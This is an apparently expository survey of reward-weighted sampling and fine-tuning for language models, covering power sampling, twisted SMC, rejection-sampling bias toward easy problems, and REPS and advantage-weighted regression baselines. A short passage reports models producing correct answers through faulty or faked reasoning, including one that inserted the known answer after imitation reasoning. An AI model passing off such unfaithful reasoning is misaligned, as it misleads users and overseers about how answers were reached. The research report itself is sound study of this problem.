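Generating text one token at a time from the tilted distribution over whole answers requires the probabilities that this distribution implies for each token. For a prefix h (the prompt and the tokens so far), let V(h) be the average final weight of the answers that the data policy would generate from h. Before the first token, V(h) is Z(x), and after the last token it is w(x,y).

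Adding up the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin with h gives the tilted probability of the prefix, q(h|x)V(h)/Z(x), where q(h|x) is its original probability. The same formula holds for the prefix extended by a token v. Dividing the second by the first cancels Z(x) and leaves

t(v|h) = q(v|h) V(h,v) / V(h)

This is the original probability of the token, times the expected future weight after it, divided by the average of that expectation over all possible next tokens. The first token of the example gets probability 0.5 × 3.7/2.5 = 0.74. The rule has the same form as the update that Štrupl and colleagues proved for states and actions. Over a complete answer, each V in a numerator cancels the V in the next denominator, leaving only w(x,y)/Z(x).

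The future term distinguishes this rule from a local method that tilts each token by its immediate score. If token i has score rᵢ and the weight of the answer is the exponential of the sum of scores divided by β, the local method chooses v in proportion to q(v|h) exp(rᵢ/β), ignoring what is likely to follow. In the two-token text, only the ending has a score, so the local method is the same as conditional sampling and produces 64% good endings. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) derives the missing factor for token-level scores and calls it the "future correction". The local method is exact only at the final token, because nothing follows it. Computing the correction exactly at earlier tokens requires a sum over all continuations, which is as infeasible as computing Z(x).

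### Sharpening whole texts or single tokens

Much recent work on this gap concerns a weight computed from the model's own probabilities. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power α > 1 and rescales once, which is equivalent to tilting with w(x,y) = q(y|x)^(α−1). Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to the same power and rescales at every token.

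For example, suppose a model starts with token a 45% of the time and always finishes the same way, and starts with b 55% of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights a by 0.45² and b by 0.55², so a is chosen 40% of the time. The power distribution weights a by 0.45² and b by 2 × 0.275², so a is chosen 57% of the time, because it leads to the most probable single text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general and call their equivalence a common misconception. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that they coincide exactly when the product of the rescaling constants along the text is the same for every text. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the condition for a single step, where the factor for possible continuations must be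 the same for every next token the model might choose. Both are versions of the requirement that Z(x) be constant.

Karan and Du also tested whether the difference matters in practice. Their sampler repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that would produce the power distribution after enough steps. With α = 4, they compared it with low-temperature sampling on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The entries are percentages of correct answers, first with low temperature and then with power sampling:

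| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 → 74.8 | 51.2 → 57.3 | 35.3 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 → 70.6 | 52.4 → 62.2 | 30.3 → 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 47.8 → 50.8 | 58.5 → 73.2 | 29.3 → 36.4 |

All nine comparisons favour the whole-text method, although the smallest gain, 1.5 points on GPQA, is three of 198 questions. In some cases, low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. The first model scores 49.6% on MATH500 without any sharpening. Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens, so the comparison does not hold compute constant.

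In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) estimate the future term directly. At each step, their algorithm takes the most probable next tokens, generates several continuations of each, and averages the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α − 1. This average is an unbiased estimate of the future term, but the next-token rule divides one such estimate by a sum of others, and the ratio is biased. The bias shrinks as 1/M, where M is the number of continuations per token, and a statistical correction called the jackknife reduces it to the order of 1/M². Ji and colleagues report results comparable to reinforcement learning on several tests, with less than a tenth of the delay of Karan and Du's method.

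The next-token rule reproduces a chosen distribution over whole texts exactly, but this does not always produce better text, because the chosen distribution may be a poor target. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studies two common methods that discard improbable next tokens: top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-π, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a given total probability. The usual implementation rescales the remaining probabilities at every token. The global version gives weight 1 to any text made up entirely of permitted tokens and weight 0 to all others, then rescales once. In most configurations with the Pythia language models, the global version did worse. Compared with the usual version, it lowers the probability of texts that pass through points where the model is unsure, because the permitted tokens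 cover less of the original probability there.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Generating continuations for every candidate token takes a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues instead train a function, called a twist, to estimate V(h) from the prefix. They combine it with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts in parallel. At each step, the sampler adds a token to every partial text and gives each text a weight. It then draws a new set from these texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts are likely to be drawn several times, and poor ones tend to drop out.

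If the tokens come from the original model, the weight at each step is the twist after the new token divided by the twist before it. For the last token, the actual final weight replaces the twist in the numerator. With an exact twist in the two-token example, 1,000 partial texts would start as about 500 zeros and 500 ones, with weights 3.7/2.5 = 1.48 and 1.3/2.5 = 0.52. Resampling would turn them into about 740 zeros and 260 ones. After the second token is added and the final weights are applied, 80% of the texts would be good.

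A poor twist does not change the target, because the last step uses the true weight, and the errors disappear as the number of partial texts grows. However, a poor twist wastes samples, since the sampler may discard a text that would have ended with a high weight. The sampler can also use the twist to choose tokens, by multiplying the original probability of each next token by its twist and rescaling. This is the next-token rule with an estimate in place of V. Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively. They raise it on prefixes of samples from the tilted distribution, or an approximation of it, and lower it on prefixes that the current twist makes probable.

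In their main test of the sampler, Zhao and colleagues had a small model trained on children's stories continue the opening "Once upon a time, there was a". They targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. These are so rare that finding one by ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. They measured how tightly each method could bound log Z from above and below, because a small gap proves that the method's samples are close to the tilted distribution. When they weighted only complete stories from the original model, they generally found no qualifying story. Resampling partial stories with the learned twist gave tight bounds with enough samples. Using the twist to choose tokens did the same with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and adding resampling then made no visible difference.

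They also compared twists with policies trained directly for the same targets. For product reviews that begin "I bought this", the target weighted each review by the probability that it was a one-star review. Choosing tokens with the contrastive twist gave a KL(π‖t) of 0.55, compared with 1.04 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 0.72 for distributional policy gradient, which minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(t‖π). The twist also had the lowest KL(t‖π). However, PPO had a lower KL(π‖t) than the twist on a toxic-story task with a smoother target, and distributional policy gradient was best at filling in missing text. The review and story tasks each used a single prompt, so the methods learned to favour only text that the model writes itself and did not have to weigh one prompt against another.

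### Segment-level weights in pretraining

An early application of reward-weighted regression to language models used local weights. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for ways to discourage undesirable text during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large collections of documents. They divided each document into segments s₁, s₂ and so on (sentences, or lines of code), scored each with a reward R, and maximised

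Σᵢ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) log π(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

The objective weights each segment by its own reward only, so in an exact fit the rewards of later segments have no effect on the probability of an earlier one. Suppose that harmless sentences have weight 1 and offensive ones 0.1, and that an offensive sentence follows one harmless opening half the time and never follows another. The objective leaves the relative probability of the two openings unchanged. If the weight of a document were instead the product of its segment weights, the next-token rule would favour the second opening by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. This factor is relevant to these experiments because Korbak and colleagues measured undesirable text mainly in samples generated without a prompt.

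They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tested three aims: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following Python's style guide. Reward-weighted regression improved only slightly on ordinary training on these aims, and it significantly increased the models' divergence from GPT-3, their measure of lost capability. Conditional training, which is unrelated to conditional sampling, did much better. It places a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, trains on all the text with equal weight, and starts generation with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. On a test of programming ability, however, reward-weighted regression matched or exceeded conditional training.

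The missing future term may have contributed to the weak results. Filtering accepted or rejected whole documents by their average reward, so later text affected whether a document's opening was kept. It was the best or second-best method at reducing undesirable text, which is consistent with this explanation. But filtering also removes rejected documents completely, which a positive exponential weight never does, and this difference could also explain its results. Conditional training chooses each marker from the reward of a single segment and still gave the best overall results, so scoring segments one at a time cannot fully explain the weak results.

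## Easy prompts in filtered training data

Sampling should be conditional on the mathematical problem, because the model does not choose which problems it has to solve. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead amounts to marginal sampling. The trainer samples K answers to every problem and pools the correct ones, so each problem appears in the training data once for each correct answer.

### Pass rates and shares of the data

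The decomposition by Z(x) implies that a problem's expected share of the pool is roughly its pass rate divided by the sum of all pass rates. A larger K makes the pool bigger but doesn't change these shares.

The number of samples per problem, K, affects how many problems drop out of the filtered data. A problem with pass rate Z(x) has a (1 − Z(x))^K chance of having no correct answer among its K samples. With 16 samples, this chance is 19% for a pass rate of 10% and 85% for a pass rate of 1%. With 100 samples, the problem with the 10% pass rate is almost always included, but the one with the 1% pass rate is still missing 37% of the time.

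Pass rates are often near 0% or 100%. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematical model, to sample answers to problems from the DeepMath collection. About 40% of the problems were solved on almost every attempt, and about 18% were failed on almost every attempt.

### How DART-Math measured the bias

The clearest measurement is in *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined part of MetaMathQA, a public training set built by sampling answers to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and keeping the correct answers. People had already sorted the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, so the measurement did not depend on any model's pass rates. Level 5, the hardest, is the largest group in MATH's training set, but 51.1% of its problems had no answers among the samples kept, and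 the rest accounted for only 10.5% of those samples.

Most of the missing problems were probably within reach. Tong and colleagues sampled repeatedly from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 500 MATH test problems. With a little over 100 samples per problem, it found at least one correct answer to 90% of them, and with enough samples to more than 99%. They concluded that the trainer could fix the imbalance by sampling more on hard problems, and tried two ways of doing so:

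- **Uniform** continues sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers.
- **Prop2Diff** makes the number of correct answers proportional to the problem's fail rate, up to 192 for the hardest. Every problem gets at least one.

Both schemes stop sampling answers to a problem after a maximum number of attempts. Uniform normalises per context by sampling new answers instead of giving old ones larger weights. Prop2Diff reverses the bias towards easy problems. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the usual 9-to-1 ratio of answers becomes 1 to 1 with Uniform and 1 to 9 with Prop2Diff.

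### Results by model and benchmark

Using DeepSeekMath-7B-RL for all the answers, Tong and colleagues built a dataset of about 590,000 examples with each scheme, and a third of the same size with plain rejection sampling. The problems came from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. They fine-tuned four models on each dataset and tested them on six benchmarks, four of which had no counterpart in the training data. The entries are percentages of correct answers for plain rejection sampling, Uniform and Prop2Diff, in that order:

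| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 38.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 | 39.7 / 45.3 / 46.6 | 53.0 / 52.9 / 53.6 | 53.1 / 54.9 / 56.1 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 / 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.7 / 82.5 / 81.1 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 86.8 | 90.3 / 90.4 / 89.6 |
| CollegeMath | 24.2 / 26.9 / 29.4 | 23.9 / 27.1 / 28.8 | 41.9 / 40.1 / 40.7 | 36.8 / 38.5 / 37.9 |
| DeepMind-Mathematics | 35.6 / 42.0 / 45.1 | 41.7 / 48.2 / 48.0 | 60.2 / 60.2 / 61.6 | 62.8 / 64.1 / 64.1 |
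| OlympiadBench | 8.7 / 13.2 / 14.7 | 9.3 / 13.6 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 21.3 / 21.7 | 19.3 / 19.1 / 20.0 |
| TheoremQA | 16.2 / 16.4 / 17.0 | 14.9 / 15.4 / 19.4 | 27.2 / 32.5 / 32.2 | 28.6 / 27.4 / 28.2 |
| Average | 34.3 / 37.4 / 38.8 | 35.2 / 38.7 / 39.7 | 48.3 / 49.2 / 49.4 | 48.5 / 49.1 / 49.3 |

Balancing clearly helped the two weaker models, by three to five points on average. On GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are the easiest of the six sets, Uniform made little difference and Prop2Diff lowered the accuracy of all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points. We would expect this from moving weight away from easy problems. GSM8K is only one of the six benchmarks in the average, so a developer whose users mostly ask easy questions could reasonably prefer Uniform.

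The two stronger models gained only about one point. DeepSeekMath-7B has about as many parameters as Mistral-7B, so size alone can't explain the small gains. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, so new problems would have helped more than a better mix of answers.

Uniform and Prop2Diff restore problems that plain rejection sampling missed and add more answers to hard problems for which it found few. To separate these effects, Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for each missed problem. This barely improved accuracy on MATH, so much of the gain seems to come from having many answers to each hard problem. For easy problems, however, one answer was enough to prevent most of the loss that occurred without Prop2Diff's guarantee of one answer per problem. Removing that guarantee lowered accuracy on GSM8K by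 about eight points for small training sets.

Later results support the idea that new problems matter more for strong models. Deng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B on 100,000 examples, using answers from a newer model and extra problems from DeepMath. On the same six benchmarks, their plain baseline averaged just under 39% with Llama3-8B and 50.2% with DeepSeekMath-7B, close to the 39.7% and 49.4% that Prop2Diff reached with nearly six times as many examples. However, the two setups differ in several ways. The baseline also seems to use one correct solution per solved problem, which would remove the weighting by pass rate. It still drops problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts.

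The paper's method, TrajFusion, puts selected wrong attempts before the correct solution, and adds more of them when errors are frequent and varied. Hard problems therefore get longer training examples. This raised the averages to 41.3% and 52.3%. The extra length probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In a smaller test with the same number of wrong attempts per example, varied errors gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for repeated versions of the most common error.

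### Limits on the number of answers per problem

A correction that takes less compute is to discard surplus answers to easy problems. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did this in ReST-EM, which alternates between filtering a model's answers and fine-tuning the original model on those that remain. They sampled 32 answers to each MATH problem and 64 to each problem in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, and kept at most 10 correct answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data.

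With 32 samples, the limit mainly affects problems with a pass rate above about 31%. Below that, the number of answers is still proportional to the pass rate. For a training set of just four problems, the expected shares are:

| Pass rate | All correct answers | At most 10 per problem | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 43% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 42% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 7% | 14% | 25% | 36% |
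| 1% | 0.7% | 1% | 25% | 40% |

Limiting the number of solutions per problem also can't bring back problems that have no correct solutions. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct answer for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems. ReST-EM raised MATH test accuracy by 5.9 points for the smaller of two Google PaLM 2 models and 6.3 points for the larger. The gains were highest on problems that the original model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and lower on those it solved less often. This pattern would fit a remaining shortage of hard examples, but Singh and colleagues did not test ReST-EM without the limit, so the limit's effect is unknown.

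At the extreme, the trainer keeps one answer per problem. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample K answers to each prompt and train on the one with the highest reward, so every prompt counts once. Ranking answers within a prompt also removes the effect of any constant that a reward model adds to all the rewards for that prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, this method trains on a wrong answer when all K answers are wrong.

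### Hints for unsolved problems

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to train on problems that the model can't yet solve. The model attempted each problem once, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They noticed that when they repeated this process, the model eventually stopped solving new problems, because failed problems provided no training signal. They therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. If this reasoning ended in the right answer, they added it to the training data without the hint.

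With hints, a six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This was 12.5 points above the same model fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times as large. On addition problems, the smaller model reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training without written reasoning. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the hints, because they also include the effect of written reasoning.

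Hints restore a problem's weight in the training data but change the distribution of solutions the model learns for it. A model that has seen the answer may write solutions it would rarely produce unaided, including ones that only appear to derive the answer. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they left hints out of ReST-EM.

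### One stored solution for every problem

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) introduces TRICE, an algorithm that gives each problem equal weight without collecting a fixed number of answers. TRICE keeps one solution to each problem in memory, the first of which may come from a hinted prompt. Whenever a problem comes up in training, the current model attempts it without a hint. A correct attempt replaces the stored solution, and after a wrong attempt the algorithm trains on the stored solution again. Once a problem has a correct solution in memory, it therefore gets full weight each time it comes up. This corresponds to a logarithmic objective, in which a problem's gradient is no longer multiplied by its pass rate.

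If the model stopped changing, the stored solution would gradually approach a random draw from the tilted conditional, called the posterior in this setting. But the model keeps changing, and stored solutions to hard problems lag behind it. TRICE can also use wrong attempts to reduce noise in the gradient. It subtracts a multiple of each new attempt's gradient. That gradient averages to zero over all attempts, so the expected update stays the same.

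Phan and colleagues tuned a medium-sized PaLM 2 model by adjusting only a learned prompt. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last two columns show how many training problems ended up with a valid solution:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | Solved in training, BIG-Bench Hard | Solved in training, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | – | – |
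| TRICE without noise reduction | 67.8 | 72.8 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| TRICE with noise reduction | 72.8 | 74.7 | 98.8% | 98.8% |

TRICE did best on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, most with only 150 training examples. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored three points higher than TRICE, and it matched TRICE's 77.7% when TRICE started from a prompt with existing worked solutions. The paper's discussion lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperforms, but this is true only on BIG-Bench Hard. Most GSM8K problems are easy for the model, so there is less imbalance between them to correct. The rejection-sampling baseline also drew four solutions to each problem and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. If it averaged within each problem, this already removed part of the bias.

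### Sampling budgets

A trainer can also set the number of attempts in advance or adjust it during sampling. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample in rounds and carry only unsolved problems forward. With their example budgets of 2, 10 and 100 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 90% yields about 1.9 correct answers on average, one with 10% about 3.8, and one with 2% about 1.8. Problems across a wide range of pass rates therefore get roughly equal shares of the data, without anyone estimating those rates first. They fine-tune the original model on these answers together with examples of self-correction from an earlier stage. Continuing to train the first-stage model on the new answers alone brought only marginal gains.

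*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) presents GVM-RAFT, which distributes a sampling budget across prompts to reduce the variance of the gradient, not to balance the prompts' weights. If the trainer divides each prompt's total gradient by its number of attempts, more attempts make the estimate less noisy but leave the prompt's weight proportional to its pass rate. On three mathematical benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed about 1.25% better with GVM-RAFT than with RAFT++, a variant of RAFT, at a sample size of 8, and about 5% better at 32. The same budgeting rule gave similar results with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

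### Easy and hard solutions

Balancing training data across problems does not balance it across the different solutions to one problem. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) studies this with a simplified model of reasoning. A solution is a path through a series of states, and the probability of each step depends only on the current state, as in a Markov chain. Easy paths use only steps that the original model often takes, while hard paths include at least one rare step. For example, a model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right or by calculating the difference, but it has to calculate to compare 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0.

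They prove that, in this setting, filtering and several reinforcement-learning algorithms without a KL penalty eventually push the probability of every hard path close to zero. The model then fails on questions that only a hard path can solve. They analyse two remedies, a KL penalty and a rule that discards samples whose path is already probable enough. In a small simulation, they trained on one task and tested on it and on an untrained one. The entries are percentages of generated paths:

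| Method | Easy paths | Hard paths | Invalid paths | Valid paths on the untrained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Filtering (RAFT) | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Discarding probable paths | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 55.9 |

The remedies preserve hard paths but make a single attempt less likely to succeed. In the trained task, the easy path solves about 73% of the questions, and no hard path solves more than about 13%. Based on these figures, a single attempt would succeed roughly 70% of the time after filtering, but only 38% of the time after discarding probable paths.

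Filtering preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers to a given prompt. The theorem is consistent with this because many questions in Bu and colleagues' model share one starting state, and the policy can't tell them apart. In the simulation, the easy path is 5.5 times as probable as the most common hard path and is correct 5.5 times as often. An exact fit to the filtered samples therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 5.5, to about 30, and a second round raises it to about 166.

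Part of this bias therefore arises because some questions contribute more correct answers than others. If each question had exactly one correct path and the trainer kept the same number of correct answers to every question, the odds would stay at 5.5, because each path would count in proportion to the number of questions it solves. But if a question has several correct solutions, keeping the same number of answers per question doesn't change the relative frequencies of those solutions. Changing them requires a rule that acts on solutions, such as removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did.

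Even for a single question, small policy-gradient steps can favour the more common of two correct solutions, because the update to a solution's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to its current probability. Ordinary filtering does not have this problem if the model is fitted completely to the filtered samples. The gradient that Bu and colleagues use for RAFT has an extra factor that arises only when the samples depend on the parameters being optimised, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning treats the samples as fixed data. Bu and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply directly to large language models.

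### The costs of balancing

Finding one correct answer takes 1/Z(x) attempts on average. Forty correct answers take about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 90% and 4,000 at a pass rate of 1%. With a maximum of 2,048 attempts per problem, Tong and colleagues could reach the Uniform target for over 90% of problems with about 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a maximum of at least 8,000 attempts and more than 15 million samples to do the same. In their experiments, they drew about 150 million samples to get above 95%, which required about 160 days on one A100 processor. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might work nearly as well. Other trainers can reuse the finished dataset, but a method that resamples from its own improved model would have to repeat the sampling in every round.

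Balancing also gives more weight to correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Suppose that 1% of attempts on every problem produce such answers. On a problem that the model solves soundly 89% of the time, about 1 in 90 accepted answers has faulty reasoning. On one that it solves soundly 1% of the time, half do. Pooling all accepted answers to these two problems gives a dataset in which about 2% have faulty reasoning, and giving each problem an equal share raises this to 26%. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, so their results do not show how often this happened. Phan and colleagues saw some such solutions with TRICE, but the model still improved on most tasks. They had a more serious problem with an alternative method, which trained a separate model to write solutions after seeing the correct answer. In one run, that model imitated ordinary reasoning almost to the end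 and then inserted the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning.

Equal weighting also causes repetition when correct answers are scarce. At a pass rate of 1%, TRICE trains on the same stored solution for about 100 visits before it finds a new one. Repetition is worse when a method trains many times on a fixed set of solutions before resampling, as STaR does. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, STaR learned to reproduce its training solutions almost word for word, with a final loss per solution below 0.01 on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It then tended to generate the same solutions again in the next round. ReST-EM resamples in every round, but Singh and colleagues still saw test accuracy on APPS fall in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. They suspected overfitting to the small set of 2,342 problems, and sampling more answers to the same problems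 may not prevent that.

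## Normalising rewards within each context

Collecting the same number of correct answers to every problem works when answers are either right or wrong. When rewards are graded, the trainer can keep every sample and rescale the weights so that each context has the same total weight. Several methods do this, exactly or approximately, using only the sampled rewards. Robotics researchers derived one of them by adding a constraint on the contexts.

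### Contextual relative entropy policy search

In *Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills with Contextual Policy Search*, Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues (2013) train a robot to throw a ball at a target. The context is the target's position, which the robot can't choose. The policy outputs numbers that define the throw, including when to release the ball. The researchers train this policy with a contextual version of relative entropy policy search (REPS), which improves a policy in steps of limited size.

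In each step, the algorithm looks for a new joint distribution j(x,y) over contexts and outputs that maximises the average reward. The KL divergence between j and the old joint distribution, p(x)q(y|x), must not exceed a limit ε. The distribution of contexts must also stay the same, so the sum of j(x,y) over outputs must equal p(x) for every x. Without this second constraint, the best j would put more probability on easy targets, which would raise the average reward without making the robot better at hitting any target.

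The standard method for such problems gives each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how much the constraint costs in reward. Call the multiplier for the KL limit η and the one for context x V(x). At the optimum, the quantity

r(x,y) − V(x) − η log [ j(x,y) / p(x)q(y|x) ]

has the same value for every pair. Solving for j gives

j(x,y) ∝ p(x) q(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/η)

The multiplier η corresponds to the temperature β. Summing both sides over outputs makes the left side p(x) and the right side proportional to p(x)Z(x)exp(−V(x)/η), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/η) in context x. Therefore V(x) = η log Z(x), plus a constant that is the same for all contexts. Subtracting V(x) from the reward divides the weight by Z(x), which turns marginal sampling into conditional sampling.

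For example, suppose contexts A and B are equally common, and the data policy chooses between two outputs in each with equal probability. The rewards are 5 and 6 in A, and 1 and 3 in B, and η is 1. Without V, context A has 96% of the total weight. The constraint sets V at 5.62 for A and 2.43 for B, above the mean rewards of 5.5 and 2, so each context has 50% of the weight. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) describes V as a soft maximum of the reward. V approaches the mean reward when η is large and the highest reward when η is small.

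In practice, the algorithm finds η and V by minimising

g(η,V) = ηε + average of V(x) + η log [ average of exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/η) ]

and then fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood. (Klink and colleagues print this function without its second term. Without that term, raising V everywhere would lower g without limit.)

### Baselines shared between similar contexts

Target positions vary continuously, so the same target almost never occurs twice. If the robot makes one throw per target, an exact constraint would give every throw the same weight, and the rewards would have no effect on the policy. Kupcsik and colleagues therefore require only that the averages of certain features of the context stay the same. V(x) then becomes a weighted sum of those features, and throws at nearby targets have similar baselines.

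The relaxed constraint can fail to remove part of the shift in contexts. Suppose three equally common contexts are at positions −1, 0 and 1, with Z equal to 1, 4 and 1. If position is the only feature, the unconstrained solution already satisfies the constraint, because giving the middle context more weight doesn't change the average position. The middle context therefore gets 67% of the weight instead of 33%. Adding the square of the position as a second feature restores equal shares.

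In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) used contextual REPS to teach a robot arm to hand a water bottle to a person walking past. The context was the speed of the person's hand, usually between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. The policy chose seven settings, such as the stiffness of the arm and how readily the fingers released the bottle. After each handover, the person either rated it from 1 to 10 or compared it with another, and a statistical model estimated rewards from this feedback. The first policy update used 40 handovers, and each later update added 10.

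Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. The learned policy also adapted to the context by making the arm's vertical stiffness 281 newtons per metre lower for a hand moving at 1 metre per second than for a stationary one, which reduced the force on the person. However, Kupcsik and colleagues did not test a version without the baseline, so we can't tell how much the baseline contributed.

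Fabisch (2019), in *Empirical Evaluation of Contextual Policy Search with a Comparison-based Surrogate Model*, names the baseline as one of the key advantages of contextual REPS, but notes that the algorithm is sensitive to its settings and tends to converge too early. Fabisch works with a different algorithm, which ranks samples from all contexts by reward minus a fitted baseline. A second model predicts these ranks to save experiments. In preliminary tests, subtracting the baseline before ranking was crucial, though Fabisch gives no figures comparing this with ranking by raw reward.

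Klink and colleagues relax the constraint on contexts. Their algorithm first shifts training towards easier contexts, those with a high V(x), and then gradually returns to the target distribution. In one simulation, an agent had to steer a point through a gap in a wall, and the context was the gap's position and width. When the target contexts were narrow gaps far from the centre, ordinary contextual REPS settled on a poor solution. The new algorithm avoided it by starting with wide central gaps. Extra weight on easy contexts can thus help early in training. Plain reward weighting also favours easy contexts, but it has no schedule for returning to the original mix.

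### Advantage-weighted regression

Minimising g is more complicated than ordinary supervised learning. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replace this step with a regression. They fit V(x) by least squares to the observed returns (the total future reward after each action), so that it estimates the mean return in each state. They then fit the policy to the recorded actions with weights exp((r − V(x))/β), where r − V(x) is called the advantage.

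The paper derives this method from a KL-penalised optimisation problem whose optimal policy contains the factor 1/Z(x). It drops this factor without comment when it turns the policy into a training loss. It attributes the baseline V(x) to its choice of objective, which is the improvement over the old policy instead of the reward itself. But V(x) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels out of the optimal policy. Subtracting V(x) affects the loss only because the loss leaves out 1/Z(x), and the subtraction is an approximate substitute for that factor.

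The approximation is easy to calculate when the rewards in a context follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/β) is then

Z(x) = exp(m/β + σ²/2β²)

Subtracting the mean removes the first term in the exponent and leaves a factor of exp(σ²/2β²). The REPS baseline, which equals m + σ²/2β when η = β, removes both. The remaining factor grows quickly with the spread of the rewards:

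| Standard deviation of rewards | Remaining factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5β | 1.1 |
| β | 1.6 |
| 2β | 7.4 |
| 3β | 90 |

Contexts with variable rewards therefore still count more than contexts with uniform ones. In the example with contexts A and B, subtracting the means gives 42% of the weight to A and 58% to B, because the rewards in B are further apart.

With right-or-wrong rewards, subtracting the mean can reverse the bias. Suppose β is 0.2 and two prompts have pass rates of 90% and 10%. With weights of exp(r/β), the easy prompt has 8.5 times as much weight as the hard one. After subtracting each prompt's mean reward, the hard prompt has 6.4 times as much weight as the easy one, because its correct answers score far above its mean.

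Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones can destabilise training. A cap limits the remaining factor, but it gives the same weight to all outputs whose weights would exceed it, even if some are much better than others.

Most of a robot's states result from its own earlier actions. In the two-token example, normalising the weights of whole texts after each first token removed the preference for the better first token. Advantage-weighted regression avoids this problem because it weights each action separately, based on that action's return. An action that leads to a good state has a high advantage in the state where the agent chose it, regardless of the baseline used in later states.

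Advantage-weighted regression scored higher than reward-weighted regression on all six simulated control tasks, including a two-legged walker (5,813 versus 406), a four-legged robot (5,067 versus 181) and a spacecraft landing (229 versus 185). Besides the baseline, it has other improvements, such as reusing data from earlier policies. When Peng and colleagues removed only the baseline, performance dropped noticeably. They rank the baseline and data reuse as the two most important parts of the method.

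This is the most direct evidence that baselines help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mix of states, because large returns also produce extreme weights when there is no baseline. If a cap then reduces most of those weights to the same value, the policy mainly imitates its training data.

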